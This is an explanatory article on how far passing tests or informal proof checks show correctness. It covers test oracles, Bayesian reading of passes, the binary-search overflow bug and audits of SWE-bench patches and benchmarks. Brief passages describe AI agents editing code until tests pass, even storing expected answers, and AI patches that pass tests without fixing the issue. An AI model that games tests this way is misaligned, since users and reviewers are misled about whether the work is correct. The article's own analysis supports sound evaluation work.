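# Partial verifiability of test-passing code and informally checked proofs

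## What a check can and cannot settle

A check is a procedure that takes a piece of work and returns pass or fail. It can settle some claims completely. For example, multiplying 17 by 23 gives 391, which shows that 391 is not prime. But testing a sorting function on fifty lists only partly settles the claim that it sorts every list. The function may sort all fifty correctly and still drop an item from the fifty-first because that list contains the same number twice.

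Most claims about computer programs, numerical results and mathematical proofs are partly checkable. When two people, or a person and an AI assistant, disagree over a program, somebody proposes a recheck, meaning a further check made after the dispute began, and expects it to settle the matter. Sometimes it does, but how much a pass should count depends on what the check covered and how often it passes work that is wrong.

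### The claim, the test and the machinery

Any check involves a claim in dispute, such as "this function sorts every list", and a narrower claim that the procedure tests, such as "this function gave the right output on these fifty lists". It also relies on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the verdict to hold, such as the program that runs the tests, the computer it runs on, and the record of right answers.

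*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl) formalizes this picture for software testing, and *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (Shin and Bae, 2016) restates it compactly. Take a program p, a test t, and a specification s, which states in ordinary or formal language what the program is supposed to do. The relation corr(p, s) holds when the program meets the specification, and corr_t(t, p, s) holds when it does so while running test t. Both relations are theoretical. In practice, a tester has a test oracle, o(t, p), which is whatever decides whether the program's output on that test is right. Testers usually assume that o approximates corr_t. If corr(p, s) is true, then corr_t(t, p, s) is true for every test, but corr_t being true for fifty tests does not imply that corr(p, s) is true.

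Any two of the three parts can fail to match. For example, the claim can cover more than the procedure tests. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited the evidence behind software that proposes fixes ("patches") for buggy code and keeps the ones that pass the tests. One collection in their audit holds 1,988 passing patches, and the people who assembled it labelled 83 of them correct.

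The testing machinery can also misreport the results of the tests it ran. SWE-bench, a benchmark that sets AI systems to fix real bugs in public code, uses a program to read the test logs and decide which systems succeeded. Wu and colleagues recount that repairs to this log reader alone changed the verdict on 64 patches in one subset of the benchmark and on 79 in another that overlaps it. The machinery can also depend on the code it is testing. In an early repair experiment on the programming language PHP, the setup let the patched PHP interpreter take part in judging its own tests.

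People tend to suspect the checks last. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on rebuilding software with AI coding agents, lists 28 defects in its own test suite. Twenty-four caused correct work to fail, and two let incorrect work pass. The team had first blamed the model in all but one case.

### Four kinds of check

Tests are the most familiar kind of check. A test suite is a collection of inputs to run through a program, with an oracle to judge each output. The oracle may be a list of expected answers, an older program that people trust, or a person looking at the screen. The suite only samples the program's behaviour, so it may miss the inputs on which the program goes wrong.

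Mathematicians mostly check written proofs by reading them. An informal proof is written for human readers and leaves out steps they are expected to supply. A reader who reports no errors has established only that they found none. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, observes that everyone has at some time understood and believed a proof and later seen an error in it.

Computers usually store a fixed number of digits, so a program that should return 1/3 returns a rounded value, and the test needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected answer that it will accept. Shin and Bae use this case to show that "different" has no meaning until someone defines it, since 0.3333 and 1/3 are strictly different but count as equal for some purposes. The two numbers differ by about 0.00003, so a program that returns 0.3333 passes with a tolerance of 0.0001 and fails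 with a tolerance of 0.00001.

A formal proof spells out every step in a fixed logical language so that a program can check it. People write and check such proofs in software called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one mathematicians use most. Lean's kernel is a small program inside it that accepts or rejects each proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions in Lean's logic and check them.

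Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, class proof checkers as perfect verifiers and unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) as imperfect ones. That division is fair for the formal statement. But the dispute is usually about an informal claim, and *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, explicitly says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof but not that it is the statement somebody intended.

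Pollack had made the same distinction in 1997. A machine can answer the formal question of whether a file contains a valid derivation, but a person has to answer the informal question of whether the theorem means what its author claims. That person has to read the statement, its assumptions and the definitions behind it, but not the thousands of lines of proof. A formal statement is a faithful formalization if it means the same thing as the informal claim.

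### Counterexamples and passes

A single counterexample, meaning an input or case on which a general claim is false, is enough to refute the claim. If there are infinitely many cases, no number of passed tests can prove it. Dijkstra's maxim in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) is that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which is that if a function has finitely many possible inputs, someone can try them all.

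Even a finite set of inputs can be too large to test exhaustively. Dijkstra describes a university computer with circuitry for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. Trying them all would take about 570 years at a million multiplications a second, or about seven months at a billion a second.

The summer of 2026 supplied an unusually clean counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take n complex numbers to n others by polynomial formulas. If a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is nowhere zero, the map is invertible near each point, since no two nearby points land on the same spot. The conjecture was that for polynomial maps this makes the whole map invertible. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables, found with the AI model Claude Fable, for which it fails. Terence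 Tao gives it in full on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With the variables renamed x, y and z, the three output coordinates are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and a reader can check the other eight coordinates by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the map in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. The counterexample shows that the conjecture is false in three or more variables, but the two-variable case remains open.

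John D. Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that, a couple of days after the counterexample was discovered, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had previously believed the conjecture. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found and the problem was still open, and it asked for a source. The formulas and the three points are enough for the user to check the counterexample without one.

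Suppose somebody had spent that June trying millions of polynomial maps and found no counterexample. The result would have been almost no evidence for the conjecture, because the search would almost certainly have missed a counterexample even if one existed. According to Tao, more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel for a map of this degree to have a constant determinant, so brute force was highly unlikely to find one. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on doing economic theory with AI agents, similarly cautions that when an AI reviewer fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made failed. Its example of a weak attempt is a numerical check run with a single random seed.

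A failed test refutes a program only if the test is right. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 records of programs that had passed a weak test suite but failed a stronger one. It confirmed that the program was wrong in 47.57% of them, down from 68.84% under an earlier version of the audit's rules. Some of the remaining programs failed because the extra tests rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. Others followed a different output convention or hit a resource limit. So a failing input becomes a counterexample once somebody has confirmed that the input is allowed and that the expected answer is correct. This takes a few seconds for 17 × 23, but when the specification is vague, the whole dispute can be about these two points.

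### What a pass does to the probability

How strongly a pass supports a claim is a matter of arithmetic, given three numbers. Let c be the prior probability that the work is correct, meaning the probability before the check. Let s be the pass rate for correct work and f the pass rate for wrong work. Bayes' rule then gives

P(correct, given a pass) = cs / (cs + (1 − c)f)

Suppose c = 0.6, s = 0.98 and f = 0.25. Out of a thousand pieces of work, the results would be:

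| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 588 | 12 | 600 |
| Wrong | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 688 | 312 | 1,000 |

Of the 688 that pass, 588 are correct, so the probability of correctness after a pass is about 0.855. Of the 312 that fail, 12 are correct, so the probability after a fail is about 0.04. A fail changes the probability much more than a pass does, which is a milder form of the asymmetry described on the previous pages. A pass multiplies the odds of correctness by s/f, which is 3.92 here, and so raises them from 1.5:1 to 5.88:1. A pass would change nothing if f equalled s, and would settle the claim whatever the value of c if f were zero.

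The probability of correctness after a pass depends heavily on the prior. With the same s and f but c = 0.1, it is only about 0.30.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, applies the formula to AI systems that produce many candidate answers and submit one that a checker accepts. For a given task, the chance that the submitted answer is correct rises with the number of candidates and levels off at cs / (cs + (1 − c)f). Producing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but doesn't make a passing answer more likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing attempts are, the weak model cannot match it by retrying.

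A pass can even lower the probability that the code is correct, if the tests are bad enough. *CVeDRL* (2026) models tests that an AI system has written. Correct code passes such a test with probability s = p, where p is the chance that the test's expected answer is valid. Wrong code fails only if the test reaches the faulty part, with probability r, and the expected answer is valid, so it passes with probability f = 1 − rp. A pass therefore raises confidence only when p is greater than 1/(1 + r). If a test reaches the fault half the time, its expected answer has to be valid more than two-thirds of the time for a pass to raise confidence.

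All of these numbers depend on the work being checked as well as on the check. The value of f, for example, varies with the kind of wrong work the check receives. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 21 language models judge one another's answers. They found that models that were better at solving problems passed a larger share of the wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. For the same reason, using a second pass in the formula as if it were independent evidence can overstate the result.

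### Two error rates under one name

A false pass is wrong work that passes, and a false failure is correct work that fails. The false-pass rate, f, is the share of wrong work that passes. In the thousand cases, 100 of the 400 wrong cases pass, so f is 25%. The share of passing work that is wrong is 14.5%, or 100 of the 688 passing cases. Researchers have used "false positive rate" for both.

Lu and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a system that writes programs for programming contests, uses it for the share of passing programs that are wrong. To see whether extra tests had improved its dataset, the team inspected one passing program for each of 50 problems that a model had apparently solved, and reported that the rate had fallen from 62% to 4%. *Precise Debugging Benchmark*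 (2026) also calculates the rate among passing programs. Its figure of 1.85% is 4 wrong patches among 216 that passed the tests and differed from the reference fix.

A checker's false-pass rate can differ greatly from the share of its passes that are wrong. In one batch of proofs in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), the AI model GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 wrong proofs. The batch contained no correct proofs, so its false-pass rate was about 15%, but 100% of its passes were wrong.

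The same is true of program repair. In the collection of 1,988 passing patches, only 83 were correct, so nearly 96% were wrong. The tests may still have rejected most wrong patches, which the collection would leave out because it includes only patches that passed. Suppose a repair tool proposes one correct patch in every 10,000, and the tests pass every correct patch but only 0.2% of the wrong ones. About 95% of the passing patches would still be wrong. Calculating the share of wrong patches that pass from the share of passing patches that are wrong requires c and s, which can't be determined by studying only work that passed.

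A similar confusion affects reports of false failures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required features specific to the reference fix. It called this a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but as Wu and colleagues note, that is the share of tasks affected. It does not measure the share of correct patches that the new tests would fail, which cannot be calculated from a count of tasks.

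## Why code passes its tests and is still wrong

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the stretch where the value could be. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats the step on the other half. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the version in Java's standard library, which Bloch had written, contained a bug that lay there for about nine years. In outline the program does this:

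```
low = 0
high = length - 1
while low <= high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2
    if a[mid] < key:       low = mid + 1
    else if a[mid] > key:  high = mid - 1
    else:                  return mid
return -(low + 1)
```

Positions start at 0, and the division drops any fraction. If the value is absent, the program returns a negative number that encodes where the value would belong.

The bug is in the line that computes the midpoint. A Java `int` holds whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. When low + high exceeds that, the sum wraps round to a negative number. The midpoint is then negative too, so the program tries to read an item at a negative position and crashes.

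A programmer might test the function like this:

| Array | Value sought | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 4 | −3 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 9 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 10 | −6 |
| (empty) | 7 | −1 |

The program passes all six tests. The searches for 5 and 4 on their own run every line and take every branch.

The program fails when it searches for the last item in an array of 2³⁰ + 1 distinct items. That item is always in the upper half, so low climbs until low and high both equal 1,073,741,824. Their sum is 2³¹, one more than an `int` can hold, so it wraps round to −2,147,483,648 and the midpoint becomes −1,073,741,824. With one item fewer, the largest possible sum is 2,147,483,646, which fits, and the program never fails. It is therefore correct on every array of up to about a billion items. A billion 32-bit integers fill about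 four gigabytes of memory, so few people would test an array large enough to expose the error.

Writing the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2 fixes the bug, because no intermediate result is larger than high. Bloch's first fix for C and C++ was itself wrong, because it still added two signed integers, and the C99 standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows. Bloch corrected it in 2008 after a reader pointed this out. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had contained the original bug for two decades, although Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. Bentley described the midpoint as the average of the two numbers, which holds for whole numbers in mathematics but can fail for an `int` because the sum may overflow.

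### How wrong code gets a pass

The untested input is usually much more ordinary than a billion-item array. One SWE-bench task was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, and *SWE-ABS* found 25 patches that passed it without converting the password to text. All of them fail when the password is stored as a number. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, describe a similar case from the plotting library seaborn, where a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test had values missing from both x and y. One AI system's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and then raised an error if the lists had different lengths, so it fails when only x has a missing value.

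Sometimes a test runs the faulty code and the program produces a wrong result, but the test doesn't check for the error. The assertion is the part of a test that compares the output with what it should be. A test could run a sorting function on fifty lists and assert only that each output has as many items as the input. A function that returned every list unsorted would pass. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) distinguish triggering a fault from detecting it in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's, and it detects the fault if the output also differs from what the test's oracle specifies.

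The oracle, which decides whether a test passes, can itself be wrong. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call the difficulty of distinguishing correct from possibly incorrect behaviour for a given input the "test oracle problem". Specifications and known relations between outputs can help (sorting a list should give the same result as sorting a shuffled copy of it). Where neither is available, a person has to judge. For example, a shop might give a discount on orders of more than 100 items, but a programmer takes this to mean 100 or more. The code then gives the discount at exactly 100, and the programmer's test passes because it is based on the same misreading.

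This matters more now that AI systems write both the code and the tests. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs for three sets of programming tasks, and kept the faulty program for each task that failed the fewest reference tests. Tests that a model wrote before any code existed caught 25% of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Neither figure describes AI-written code in general, since the selection favoured faults that are hard to catch, but the drop shows that tests catch fewer faults when the model has seen the faulty code before writing them.

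*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that when models wrote tests from buggy code, an average of 2.98% of the tests were useful, meaning that they failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. Many others did the reverse, so they would have flagged the repair as a mistake. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in which a model asserted that the result should be false when it was shown the buggy version of a function, but true when it was shown the correct version.

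*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that some older test generators, such as EvoSuite, are designed to record what a program currently does and assert that it should keep doing so. These assertions help detect later changes, but they are not evidence that the current behaviour is right. Having a person read the assertions is an unreliable remedy. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) found that programmers judge LLM-generated assertions poorly and are too confident in their judgments.

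Code can also end up fitted to the tests. A person, repair tool or AI agent that keeps editing code until the tests pass may produce a program that handles the tested inputs and little else. The crudest version stores the expected answers and returns them. Chandramohan, Jancic and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair*, describe milder cases from a repair tool they built at Oracle. In one, a library was supposed to turn text into one type of number if it contained a decimal point and another type if it did not. The relevant test used only 4.5, and the tool's patch always returned the decimal type. The tool had also written a formal specification of the function, which contained the same mistake. In another case, the code was supposed to change "mb" at the end of a word. The patch passed every test in the suite but mishandles "mb123".

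Finally, the same program can pass on one run and fail on the next. Suppose two withdrawals of 30 reach an account holding 100 at nearly the same moment. If both read the balance before either writes it back, both write 70, and the account ends with 70 instead of 40. A test that makes the withdrawals one after the other never triggers this error, and a test that makes them together may trigger it once in a thousand runs. Bloch remarks that testing every input to such a program would not be enough, because every internal state would have to be tested too. The operating system and programming language version can also change the outcome. A user and an AI assistant who get different results from the same suite may both be reporting accurately, so they should compare their setups before arguing about the code.

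### What no finite suite can prove

For any finite list of tests, somebody can write a program that gives the right answers on those inputs and wrong answers on all others. A tester who sees only the outputs of those tests cannot tell it from a correct program. Dijkstra concluded that anyone who wants to be convinced of a program's correctness has to look at its structure. He also pointed out that each component has to be very reliable, because a program with N components, each correct with probability p, is correct with probability about pᴺ. With a hundred components that are each 99% likely to be correct, the whole program has about a 37% chance of being correct.

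In 1975 two researchers appeared to contradict the maxim that testing never shows the absence of bugs. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly structured tests can show exactly that. Their theorem concerns test criteria, which are rules for what counts as a thorough set of tests. Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, restate the two conditions it needs:

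- A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it agree: when the program passes one, it passes them all.
- A criterion is valid if, for every error in the program, some test set that satisfies the criterion can reveal it.

Suppose a criterion for test sets is both valid and reliable, and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program had an error, some other satisfying test set would reveal it, because the criterion is valid. But the program would pass that set too, because the criterion is reliable. This is a contradiction, so the program is correct.

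The proof is sound, but such a criterion is hard to find. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion meets both conditions in general. Weyuker and Ostrand added in 1980 that, for any given program, every criterion meets at least one of them. This offers little reassurance, because a criterion counts as reliable even if the program passes every test set that satisfies it and the error is never revealed. For example, the six binary search tests all use arrays of fewer than a billion items, and requiring arrays of that size is a reliable criterion in this sense.

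What testing can prove therefore depends on what we assume about the program. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, found a class of programs for which one test is enough. These programs take a nested list apart and reassemble the pieces, with no conditions or loops and no needless steps. If every item in the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from. Two such programs that agree on that input agree on every input for which both are defined.

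Their second example is the decision table, a program that looks up a combination of yes/no conditions to decide what to do. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Under a few assumptions, far fewer tests, at most two for each entry in the table, are enough to distinguish the program from every other table with the same conditions and actions. One assumption is that no two rules lead to the same set of actions. Budd and colleagues give a pair of tables that violate this assumption and agree on eight test inputs chosen by the same method, but disagree on a ninth.

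Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* similarly makes the problem manageable by considering only the control structure of programs that behave as finite-state machines. Nobody knows whether such assumptions hold for ordinary programs. Even a weaker claim about how often a program fails requires assumptions, mainly about how the tests were chosen.

### Coverage, mutants and properties

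Since no practical criterion guarantees correctness, testers use approximations, most commonly coverage. Statement coverage is the percentage of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the percentage of its decision outcomes that they take. Full path coverage requires running every route through the program, which is rarely possible because each extra loop iteration makes a new route. Low coverage is informative because a test cannot find a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is less informative. The six tests of binary search have full statement and branch coverage. And as Zhu and colleagues note, coverage does not depend on whether the outputs were right, so a suite with no assertions can score 100%.

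Mutation testing measures how well a program's tests detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. A test kills a mutant if the mutant and the original program give different outputs on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, leaving out those that behave exactly like the original. If a mutant survives, the tester writes a test to kill it. Budd and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a competent programmer's program is either correct or close to a correct one, and that tests able to catch very small changes also catch larger ones. They call the second assumption the coupling effect.

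Binary search satisfies the first assumption about as well as any program could, since the correct version differs in one expression. Suppose a mutation tool replaced (low + high) / 2 with low + (high − low) / 2. The mutant would be the correct program, but no array of ordinary size would distinguish it from the original, and the tester would probably dismiss it as equivalent. Budd and colleagues also prove that automation cannot avoid this problem in general. A method that always produced tests satisfying the mutation criterion could also decide whether two programs are equivalent, and no method can do that for most interesting programming languages.

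In property-based testing, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to look for an exception. For binary search, the property might be that if the value is in the array, the program returns a position that holds it. The programmer doesn't have to work out each expected answer, and random inputs often include combinations nobody would have thought of. But the property can be too weak. A sorting function that drops repeated items still satisfies "the output is in increasing order", so the programmer also needs to check that the output contains the same items as the input, the same number of times. The generator also limits what is tested, since no practical generator produces arrays of a billion items.

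Hamidi and colleagues measured how well coverage and mutation work when AI systems write both the code and the tests. They collected 73,785 faulty programs from five models on four sets of tasks and removed 43,272 that almost any test would catch. From the rest they kept the fault that was hardest to catch for each task, which left 6,066. For each criterion, they built 100 small test suites by drawing tests at random from a large AI-written pool until each suite scored as high on that criterion as the whole pool.

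| Criterion | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | about 1–2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | about 1–2% |
| Mutation | 32.2% | about 1–2% |

The test suites made about a third of the faulty programs misbehave, but nearly all of these programs still passed because the expected answers were wrong. Hiding the code from the model and having it work out the expected answers from the task description improved detection by about 6.6% on average. Mutation did no better than plain coverage at triggering these faults, and Hamidi and colleagues suggest that language models make different kinds of mistakes from the ones that mutants imitate. The false-pass rate of 98% or more applies to faults chosen because they were hard to catch, and it would be low for the 43,272 easy ones.

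### Strengthening the tests for SWE-bench

Several teams have rechecked code that had already passed its tests. Yu and colleagues had an AI model write extra tests for two subsets of SWE-bench, Lite (300 tasks) and Verified (500 tasks that human reviewers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests). They used the fix adopted by the project's developers as the standard for correct behavior. When a patch behaved differently from that fix on a new test, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

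They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 23 in Lite and 26 in Verified, with some in both. Of the patches that had passed the old tests on these tasks, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong in Lite and 92 of 584 (15.7%) in Verified. Both percentages cover only tasks whose tests were already known to be weak. Across all tasks, the wrong patches this method found were a much smaller share of those that had passed.

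*SWE-ABS* searched harder, in two stages. The first is about code that the old tests never run:

1. A language model reads the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests, and writes new tests that include unusual cases.
2. The model looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference fix, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. Only tests that the reference fix still passes go forward.
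3. A program analysis finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, within the same function or class.
4. A coverage tool reports which of those lines the tests still miss, and the model writes tests for them.

The second stage applies the idea of mutation testing, but a language model makes the mutants, and they are plausible wrong fixes instead of swapped symbols:

1. The model alters the reference fix to produce patches that are subtly wrong yet pass the original tests.
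2. Three models vote on whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves the same as the reference fix.
3. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model writes a further test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

The researchers then ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 leading AI systems. All of these patches had passed the original tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%, and 251 of the 500 tasks had at least one rejected patch. The top system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which put it in fifth place. On the same patches, the tests from *UTBoost* rejected only 105, so a low count of wrong patches may be due as much to weak tests as to correct patches.

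Most of the gain came from simply asking for more tests. The tests from the first step caught at least one bad patch on 190 tasks. Coverage raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. The small gain from coverage fits the binary search results, where the tests ran every line and still missed the fault. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. Of these, 47 had logic errors, 35 were incomplete fixes, and only 14 had a wrong data type or a mistake at a boundary.

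The 19.78% figure depends partly on judgement because it includes, after manual corrections, the 53 tasks whose new tests were over-specific. Without those tasks, 1,683 patches are still rejected, or about 15%. SWE-Proof, a formal verification project, overturned a roughly similar share, 26.8%, of the test-passing patches it examined. All of these percentages are shares of passing patches, so none is the false-pass rate of the original tests.

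### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Software projects also require more of a patch than passing the tests. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI systems from mid-2024 to late 2025, without knowing who or what had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged and accepted only 68% of them, which gives an idea of how much reviewers vary. After adjustment for this variation, the maintainers' rejection rate for AI patches that passed the tests was still roughly half. On average, the test scores were 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores.

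Only some of the rejected patches were incorrect, so the reason for a rejection matters more than the rejection itself when judging whether code is correct. The maintainers gave a main reason for each one. Some patches were false passes, which either did not fix the problem or fixed it and broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour do not check. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more passing patches that did not fix the problem than its predecessor. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that patches which would earlier have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for quality. The AI systems also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again.

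### When correct code fails

Tests go wrong in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. A task for the code checker pylint had tests that import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. A correct solution with a different name for the function fails before any test of its behaviour has run.
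- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not ask for. One set of tests for the algebra library SymPy came from a change that fixed three problems, and the description covered one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them, so bad tests would be more common among them. If all the other tasks in the set of 500 were sound, the overall rate of bad tests would be about 16%. The maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. The sample was small and non-random, but it also suggests that a failure on an ordinary task usually reflects a real problem with the patch, while a failure on a task that every good system fails may well be due to a bad test.

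OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate review with five engineers on each task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. The broken tasks include some whose tests are so lenient that incomplete work could pass. The two reviews disagreed about how often this was the main fault, with the agents putting it at 4.1% of all tasks and the engineers at 9.4%.

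Passes on such tasks can also be odd. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

Tests that AI systems write for themselves have the same weakness. *Nexus* (2025) examined incorrect tests by a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, and found that the usual fault was a wrong expected answer, as in 88.89% of the incorrect tests for one set of tasks. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured current models on 619 tasks, using 27,749 patches that pass the official tests and 54,830 that fail them. They ran each model's tests on all the patches for a task and averaged over tasks:

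| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests reject many correct patches as well as wrong ones. Suppose a patch has an even chance of being correct and every run counts as either a pass or a fail. By Bayes' rule, passing these tests raises the probability that the patch is correct to about 81%, while failing them lowers it only to about 36%. A pass is therefore stronger evidence than a fail, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. For 9.21% of tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's tests exposed the original bug, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one, and no other model had a higher share.

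In these figures, "correct" means that the patch passes the official tests, which doesn't settle whether it behaves as intended. In one task, the web server Caddy would not start if its `default_bind` setting listed more than one address. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference fix. The test ignored the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The bug report mentions neither the order nor an empty setting. Rerunning the two suites would produce the same disagreement, so someone has to decide what the setting is supposed to do.

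## What a run of passed tests says about the failure rate

Even when everyone agrees on what a program should do and every expected answer is right, a run of passed tests does not show how often the program will fail in use. Statistics can put a limit on the failure rate if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the program will meet. Let p be the probability that the program fails on a random input from real use. It passes one such test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

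A high failure rate makes a long run of passes unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the probability of the run to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a program passes all of n independent random tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 passes, the bound is 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 tests the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. The rule is common in drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of 300 patients has a particular side effect, the drug may still cause it in one patient in a hundred.

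The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated runs. If the true failure rate were 1%, only 4.9% of 300-test runwould pass every test. Saying that this program's rate has a 95% probability of being below 1% requires a prior. The simplest prior treats every failure rate p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, Bayes' rule gives p the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. This puts 95% of the probability below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1)), which is almost the same as the bound without a prior, and the expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2).

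| Passes | 95% upper bound | 3/n | Expected failure rate, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 1.9% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | 0.033% |

Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over the same density gives the probability that the program runs m more times without a failure, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m = n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), just over one half. After 300 passes, the program therefore has about an even chance of getting through the next 300 uses without a failure. The probability stays above 95% only for the next 15 uses.

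### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, obtained the same result for programs that run continuously. They assume that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer begins with no particular belief about it. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving t more hours is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀.

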